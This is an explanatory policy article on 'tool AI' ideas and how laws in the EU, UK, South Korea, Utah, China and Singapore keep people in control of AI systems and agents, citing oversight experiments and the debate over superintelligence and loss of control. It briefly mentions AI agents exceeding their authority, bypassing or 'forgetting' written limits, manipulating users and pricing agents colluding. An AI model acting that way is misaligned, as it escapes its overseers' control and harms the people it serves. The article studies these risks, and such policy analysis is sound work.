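# Tool-AI principles in enacted law and official government positions

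## The tool-only idea and how to recognise it in a law

Tool AI is artificial intelligence built to remain an instrument its users can control. A tool-only program is a policy proposal that permits this kind of AI and forbids anyone to build systems beyond it, at least until the builder can show that they are safe. Its supporters worry most about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments have also produced many laws and policies that sound similar, such as duties to keep a person in charge, limits on automated decisions, and declarations that AI must serve humanity. Some of these may carry out part of a tool-only program, but someone who had never heard of the idea could have written much of the rest.

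### From a design idea to a program for governments

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the contrast between tool and agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. Both kinds of system calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then summarises the result for a person, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent executes the action. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a large collection of AI services could together reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability across most cognitive tasks, and that agents would be only one class of product among them. Gwern Branwen objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system confined to answering questions might still manipulate its users, and that people can misuse even a safely confined system.

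Karnofsky and Drexler were mostly discussing how engineers should design AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, turned the distinction into something a legislature could enact. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, though the essay speaks only for its author. It sorts AI systems by three properties:

- Autonomy is independence of action. A strongly autonomous system performs tasks of many steps, or takes complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. A system also counts if someone could easily make it do so.
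- Generality is breadth. The system does things nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is competence. The system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent, but neither is general. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is general but falls short on autonomy and intelligence. Aguirre calls the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence the "triple intersection", and reinterprets AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence".

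Aguirre considers the combination worse than its parts because a system with all three properties can do whatever a skilled person does, and so can replace people. Companies and armies would then hand it more and more decisions because their rivals were doing the same. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI adviser works many times faster than any human and keeps being right, until the executive's job has shrunk to clicking "yes". Such a system could also do AI research at expert level, so it could design better versions of itself. This would eventually lead to superintelligence, which Aguirre thinks nobody could control. He bases this on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller needs roughly as many settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A person would have far too few to control a superintelligence.

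The argument depends mostly on this last step, and Aguirre concedes that the formal results behind it are less thorough than ordinary mathematics. He also allows that someone might one day build a general intelligence with provable safety properties.

### What stays legal

The tool-only idea still permits many kinds of AI. Aguirre regards systems with mainly one of three properties (autonomy, generality or high capability) as the least troublesome. An auction-bidding bot is mainly autonomous, a small language model is mainly general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties need more care but remain lawful, such as a highly capable and general system that only answers questions, or a personal assistant that acts on its own across many tasks but has modest abilities. A tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw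 is, but Aguirre contrasts it with a pet tiger.

Even a general and powerful system can count as a tool if people have guaranteed control of it. Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* sets two requirements for this control. People must stay deeply involved in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, stating the probability of failure and justifying that figure. The most ambitious guarantee would be a mathematical proof that a person can always shut the program down. In 2025 Aguirre thought such proofs were feasible for short programs and simple properties.

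Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. A statute that distinguishes tools from non-tools would have to work despite both problems.

### The four measures

Aguirre wants governments to start with computation, because officials can count it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Developers would report the computation used for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation, a speed that takes roughly a thousand Nvidia H100 chips.

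The second measure is a pair of hard caps on computation. The total computation behind any output of a model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and the model could not run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. As of March 2025, no trained system had reached the first cap. Aguirre would let governments adjust both caps. He relies on two things for enforcement: the small number of companies that make advanced AI chips, and security features in the chips that could meter computation and stop it unless a remote supervisor renews permission.

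Third, whoever creates or operates a system in the triple intersection would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm it does even if they had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so each company involved could be held responsible for all of the harm, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face personal and even criminal liability for gross negligence. Developers would instead face ordinary fault-based liability if they could show that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small in computing terms or guaranteed to be controllable. Aguirre hopes that this choice will lead companies to build tools voluntarily. Where they do not, courts could order a halt.

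The fourth measure is a tiered licensing system based on safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a set level.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
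| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with controllability and a "non-removable killswitch" among the requirements |
| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only the bottom row is an outright ban, and it would last until an international agreement lifted the cap. A system with all three properties that stays under the caps can in principle get a licence. So a law could serve the same aim as the tool-only program without containing the word "prohibited", if it withholds permission until someone has shown the system to be safe.

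Aguirre was still making the case in May 2026 on the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, again calling for measures including liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

### The other people who call AI a tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that keeping control of it requires no drastic intervention. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations put it to use, which takes decades because firms have to redesign their work and safety-critical fields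 adopt new methods slowly. They intend this argument to hold however fast the underlying methods improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation wherever AI can do serious harm, and cite the circuit breakers that followed the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010 as an example. But they oppose the sort of measure Aguirre proposes. In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They would rather build resilience through measures such as better defences for hospitals and power grids, or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

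The two camps disagree most concretely about whether a bottleneck exists. Aguirre likens advanced chips to enriched uranium, scarce and very hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no equivalent of uranium, since the core techniques are well known and rivals catch up with the leading models within months. They are partly discussing different things, because Aguirre means the hardware, while Narayanan and Kapoor mean the finished models and the knowledge behind them. But if developers need less and less computation to reach a given ability, the objection does weaken Aguirre's case, and Aguirre accepts that a fixed cap would then lose its value.

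A minister who says that AI is a tool and must remain under human control could belong to either camp, or to neither.

### Five questions for a legal text

1. Does it limit the system, or only its use? A ban on letting software score job applicants leaves the same software legal everywhere else. Tool-only proposals are about which systems may exist at all.
2. Which of the three properties does it touch? Rules on delegated decisions touch autonomy, and duties for general-purpose models touch generality. A computing threshold, of the kind the European Union already uses, is a rough stand-in for capability. Aguirre's concern is with all three at once, and a law that deals with one of them may miss it entirely.
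3. Can it stop a developer from building a system, or does it only attach conditions? A duty to file documents never stops anyone who is willing to file them, whereas a licence can. Aguirre faults the EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on the subject, on this ground: it does not prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence.
4. Is it binding, and does anyone enforce it? A duty without a regulator, a penalty or a starting date may change very little.
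5. Is there evidence that it came from tool-only thinking? Preambles, committee reports and sponsors' statements are the places to look. The same clause can also come from consumer protection, labour law, factory safety or a government's wish to control information.

The fourth question depends partly on the text's legal status. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed and courts apply, while a bill is a proposed statute. A regulation usually means detailed rules that a ministry or agency issues under powers from a statute, and it is equally binding within those powers. In the European Union, however, a regulation such as the AI Act is itself a full law that applies directly in every member state. An American executive order directs federal agencies, but a later president can cancel it. The 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, had already been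 cancelled when Aguirre wrote.

Soft law ranks below these and carries official weight but no direct penalty. Guidance gives an agency's view of how to comply with a law, and prudent companies tend to follow it. A standard is a technical specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies adopt it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it, although some laws treat meeting a standard as evidence of compliance. A declaration announces governments' shared intentions. No court will enforce it, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. A speech is not binding either, though it may be the best evidence of what officials think they are doing.

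Suppose a country requires every AI system that helps to treat hospital patients to have a stop button that a nurse can press. The EU AI Act has a similar requirement for its high-risk uses. The rule applies only because of where the system is used, although it looks like a limit on the system itself because it affects the product's design. A bank could legally use the same model without a button. Of the three properties, the rule affects only autonomy, and only slightly, because the system acts as independently as before until somebody presses the button. No developer has to abandon a project because of it. The rule is binding if it is in a statute enforced by fines and inspectors, but mostly not if it is in a ministry's guidance. Without some record of the drafters' reasons, the rule is more likely to come from ordinary product safety than from worry about superintelligence, since factory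 machines had emergency stops long before anyone had that worry.

Aguirre's program also includes the button, as the killswitch in the fourth row of the table. It applies to any system strong in all three properties, wherever the system is used, and the developer needs official approval of a safety plan before training begins. A hospital rule rewritten with that scope and approval requirement would be a tool-only law, even if it kept the same button.

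## Laws that require a person to oversee AI decisions

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people must be able to understand, override and halt any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. No company has to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Other oversight rules already apply. The EU has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018, and South Korea brought a supervision duty into force in January 2026. All of these rules depend on somebody noticing when the AI is wrong and acting on it, and experiments on whether people do so have been mostly discouraging.

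### Article 14 step by step

The Act can class an AI system as high-risk because it is used in a sensitive field, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Annex III lists the fields, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover goods such as medical devices and lifts. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every system in an Annex III field is high-risk. For example, software that only sorts incoming documents can fall outside the high-risk category.

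Whether a system is high-risk depends on the job it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an AI agent that screens CVs as high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions and issues refunds normally is not.

The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has most of the duties. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the product where technically feasible, or specify safeguards for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. The safeguards must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

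The people in charge must then be able to do five things. For a recruiter using a tool that ranks job applicants, they would look roughly like this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. The recruiter should know, for instance, if the tool performs poorly on foreign qualifications.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
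- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of success in the job, or a place in the top fifth of applicants.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its result.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Safely stopping software that ranks CVs is trivial, but safely stopping software that balances an electricity grid is much harder. The provider of the grid software has to work out in advance what the system should do when somebody presses the stop button.

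All five are things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and none requires a person to approve each result. Article 14 on its own would probably allow a tool to reject ten thousand applicants while one trained employee watched a dashboard, so long as that employee could understand what was happening and step in.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are the most likely users of such systems, so this exception could remove the requirement in many cases.

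Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Police who use AI to identify someone from recorded footage may not make a decision that harms that person legally based solely on the system's output. Deployers can otherwise organise the oversight as they like. Fines for breaking either article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

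### Sixteen more months

The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the Digital Omnibus was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in Annex I products is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. They apply to both Article 14 and Article 26 because the two articles are in the same chapter.

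The official reason is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. This is plausible for oversight in particular, because Nannini and colleagues report that the standard meant to give Article 14 its technical detail was still a working draft in early 2026.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 and use it without an Article 14 overseer, if the product first went on sale in 2027 and nobody had significantly redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

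The Omnibus also reduced the duties related to oversight. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure any particular level of it. The AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to industrial machinery, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

### When a signature does not count as a decision

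Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. All three exceptions require safeguards, and in the contract and consent cases the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

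The word "solely" is the weak point, because a company could hire someone to click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise be unprotected, because the agency would owe them nothing if it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

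The test in the ruling is therefore how much the machine's output determines the result. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, reports that regulators take a similar view of token reviewers. In their view, a reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Article 22 is more demanding than Article 14 because it can require a person to take part in the individual decision, while Article 14 requires only that someone be able to intervene.

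The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on automated decisions. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, with safeguards, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a much shorter oversight clause. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also plan for risks, protect users, explain results as far as is technically possible, and keep records. The Act has no equivalent of Article 14's five abilities and leaves the detail to decrees and guidelines. Enforcement is also light. A company that defies a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace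 period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Doubts about such laws predate the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies, mostly from North America and Europe, and compared what they expected of people with what experiments had found. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also concluded that the policies gave agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and let them blame junior staff when the algorithms failed.

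European Commission researchers have since run one of the largest tests. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had more than 500 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

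The researchers then had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third with a fair AI and a third with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

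The warning did not protect the applicants. Professionals working alone had tended to favour women, but those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Among those using the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. People followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

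So these overseers ignored much sound advice and still absorbed the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues call the tendency to ignore such advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The set-up was artificial, since participants predicted who could add up quickly instead of hiring anyone, and the stakes were small payments instead of a career. But the participants were the sort of professionals who would do this oversight in practice, and they had the kind of warning that Article 14 envisages.

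Two experiments from 2025 found more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen equally qualified job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, on six written cases. Half the doctors received sound advice from a language model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group's diagnostic score was 85%, and the second group's was 73%. The trial was small, but it is evidence that a training course is not enough to prevent deference.

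People both over-rely and under-rely on AI because they have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, according to *Human oversight of AI* in the psychology magazine In-Mind. Findings of over-reliance and under-reliance therefore conflict less than they seem to. Someone who can't tell good outputs from bad will override the system at the wrong times, however often they override it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person alone was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone was better.

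That pattern is awkward for any law that relies on overseers while AI keeps improving. *The oversight paradox* adds a second reason to expect trouble. People keep their skills by practising, and AI now does the work they used to practise on, so a lawyer who only reviews machine-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this among experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

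### What might make oversight work

Defenders of oversight reply that most of these overseers had no real chance of doing the job well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: enough power over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Whether an overseer meets these conditions depends on the system's design, the individual and the workplace, and an employer can improve all three.

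Article 14 meets the first two conditions reasonably well. The stop procedure and the right to override give overseers power, and the duties about understanding and interpretation give them knowledge. The article does less for self-control, since awareness of automation bias is little help to a tired person on their two-hundredth case. The Act barely addresses intentions. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Commission's participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An overseer whose employer profits from a biased system may therefore notice the bias and do nothing about it.

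The same participants complained that nobody had told them when to override the AI or whether their choices had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, therefore recommends guidelines on overriding the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. *The oversight paradox* proposes that rules require a proven ability to override the system and that people regularly work without it, as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

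These remedies are sensible, and the experiments don't refute them, since hardly any of the overseers had feedback or time to learn. But they cost money, and a deployer can argue that Article 26 does not clearly demand them. Green proposed a tougher remedy that would reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the task and that the planned form of oversight worked. Aguirre's licences work the same way, although Green was concerned with fairness in public services and would apply the test to quite simple software.

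### Utah lets the doctor step back

Utah's pilots also make permission depend on evidence, but the evidence is meant to show that the AI needs less oversight. A state office created in 2024 can temporarily waive rules for a company that wants to test AI in a regulated profession. The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After that, they check only random samples.

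In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the system could not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new prescription.

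Six months later, the state let another company's AI start new prescriptions. The one-year pilot with Nolla Health is limited to acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Doctors' review loosens sooner than in the Doctronic pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah announced the Nolla pilot alongside pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

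The consumer group Public Citizen objected to such designs in May, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, and the state would probably accept it, since the pilots are meant to test whether continuous review is necessary. The harder problem is how to measure this. For one pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors and the AI to agree in over 98% of the first 250 cases and over 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. If the reviewing doctors see the AI's answer first, some of that agreement may be automation bias, and a high score would then justify removing reviewers who had already stopped checking. Having doctors decide some cases before they see the AI's answer would help separate independent agreement from automation bias.

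A supporter of tool AI needn't object to any of this. A program that can only choose among acne creams is narrow, and Aguirre's scheme would let it act alone if it were safe enough for its purpose.

### A brake with no speed limit

Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt certain uses of AI, even when the software has limited capabilities. The Act allows any degree of autonomy, but requires more oversight as autonomy increases. Its stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is also the purpose of product safety and civil rights law.

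Article 14 can be read more generously as a small tool-only rule that bars the sale of systems people can't control for use in hiring, credit or policing. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, so no provider could lawfully sell a system for those uses if it were too fast or too complicated for anyone to oversee. Nannini and colleagues similarly think that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. The evidence on overseers suggests that the rule would mean little unless regulators interpreted "effectively" very strictly.

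Even then, it would cover only the listed uses. According to the same analysis, an agent that writes, tests and deploys software is not normally high-risk under the Act. Yet the AI research that worries Aguirre is largely this kind of work.

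## Rules on which decisions an AI agent may take alone

An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software or devices, with little human involvement. Advocates of tool-only AI want to limit autonomy above all, so a government that shared their aim would probably be strict about agents. China, Singapore and the EU all published positions on agents in 2026. China has gone furthest in separating people's decisions from the agent's, but the policy that does this also promotes agents in almost every part of the economy.

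### Three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. The Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers both a simple shopping assistant and a system that could run a factory.

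Item 6 of the Opinions calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may take
- decisions that the agent may take if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may take by itself.

The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and has the final say over them. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorised. If an agent reorganises someone's files overnight, that person should therefore be able to find out what it did and overrule it, even if the agent was allowed to decide this alone.

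Item 6 protects the person the agent works for, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person an automated decision is about. If a landlord's AI agent turns down a prospective tenant, item 6 gives the landlord the final say but does not protect the tenant.

The Opinions do not list which decisions belong in which class. Item 6 does not settle whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or approve loans, all cases that Geopolitechs raises. It also does not specify how a user must give authorisation. The lawyer Maggie Meng, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, calls the division of authority a landmark requirement but observes that authorisation is often vague, as when a user only grants an agent permissions on a device. If one tap during installation is enough, a company could treat nearly every decision as authorised.

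Item 11 adds controls that vary by field. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide what companies may use agents for. They can also require companies to register agents, test them and recall faulty ones. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, and the rules of platforms and industry bodies. There is no official list of sensitive sectors yet, but Geopolitechs expects the strictest controls in fields such as finance, health care, the courts and public security.

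Item 11 is the closest the Opinions come to a licensing system. Regulators would approve uses of agents, but a company would not need their permission to build one.

### Nineteen fields and a 70% target

Much of the document is about getting agents into use. It lists 19 fields, from farming and tourism to power grids, courts and government approvals. Several of these are probably among the sensitive sectors where item 11 calls for caution.

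The three agencies also want agents that help throughout software development, from analysing requirements to writing and testing code. They support research on planning, long-term memory and cooperation between agents, partly so that agents can handle a wider range of tasks. In Aguirre's terms, the government is trying to raise autonomy and generality together, which is the opposite of what a tool-only program would do.

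The Opinions carry out part of the "AI+" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the plan aims for over 70% adoption by 2027 of agents, smart devices and similar applications taken together.

The plan's goal for 2030 is over 90%, according to *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. The article cites survey data in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. At a factory of the telecoms company ZTE, agents decide which box of parts goes to which point on the production line, and when. But the article also cites a KPMG survey in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems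 but only 24% had made a return on the investment. One researcher interviewed for the article blamed this partly on agents' unreliability over long tasks, which keeps them out of companies' core business.

### What legal force the Opinions have

The Opinions are soft law. They contain no fines and no starting date, and most items are instructions for officials to research, explore or encourage something. In the closing part, the three agencies promise to refine "supporting policies". The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "guidelines".

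The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic Interactive AI Services became enforceable on 15 July 2026, as Meng's list of Chinese AI rules confirms. Some commentaries mistakenly give that date for the Opinions.

Companies that offer agents in China must still obey binding laws on cybersecurity, personal data and generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith warns that breaking the AI and algorithm rules can lead to fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), shutdown orders and the loss of business licences. But Meng finds that these laws no longer fit agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and that legal responsibility for automatic ordering or trading remains vague. Item 6 may yet become binding. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

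Two further steps followed in November 2026, one with legal force and one without. On 6 November, the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a pre-installed agent. These devices must now pass checks on the agent in the testing for a network access licence, according to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. If a device changes significantly, its maker must notify the ministry and have it tested again. Each agent should also carry a unique identity code.

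Xinhua's 周 (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology covers how agents use permissions and carry out tasks, and encourages app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. The network access licence gives the state leverage because manufacturers can't ignore it. However, the testing applies only to devices with preinstalled agents, so it doesn't cover an agent running on a company's own servers.

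The other step was a voluntary convention that 20 organisations launched on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, which included Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The signatories' promises include monitoring agents and building circuit breakers that activate when an agent behaves abnormally. The risks the convention addresses include agents exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control, according to 崔 (2026) in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, a report for the official Science and Technology Daily.

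The convention is not binding, as DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) notes, so its effect depends on whether companies build these protections into their products. Its signatories also promise to speed up the use of agents across industries, so the convention combines control and promotion, much as the Opinions do.

### Singapore chooses where to put the person

Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), first published guidance on agents in January 2026. The current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from 20 May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is advice for organisations that want to use agents. In it, IMDA concedes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". Agents act so fast that an overseer may not catch an unauthorised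 action before it does harm. People who have to approve every action also tire of the alerts and become prone to automation bias.

IMDA therefore advises organisations to limit what an agent can do from the start and to reserve human approval for the steps where it matters most. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. A programming agent that can read any file but change nothing might have a lot of autonomy within a small action-space. Another might be able to edit files and browse the web, but only with a person's approval at each step.

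IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- A person approves every action.
- A person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time.
- A person approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may check its work afterwards.

One of the framework's case studies applies this approach to an IT help desk. Dayos, an automation company, rated each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which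 include security changes.

These tiers look much like China's three classes of decision. The Opinions give no method for sorting decisions into classes, so a Chinese company could reasonably borrow Dayos's.

The framework also advises developers on where to put a limit. A developer can write "ask before you pay" in the agent's instructions or set up the payment system to refuse any transaction that a person has not approved. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that companies should restrict an agent's privileges outside the AI model. Such limits are harder to design for agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser, since they can do almost anything a person could do there.

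IMDA also recommends several agents with narrow roles over a single "all-powerful" one, which is close to Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services. But its reasons are security and reliability, and it acknowledges that groups of agents create their own problems. For example, pricing agents at competing companies might settle on higher prices without being told to collude.

### The EU regulates agents without defining them

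The EU AI Act does not define agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues argue that agents meet every part of this definition. They regard the lack of a separate category as deliberate, because a definition based on function does not need updating whenever designs change.

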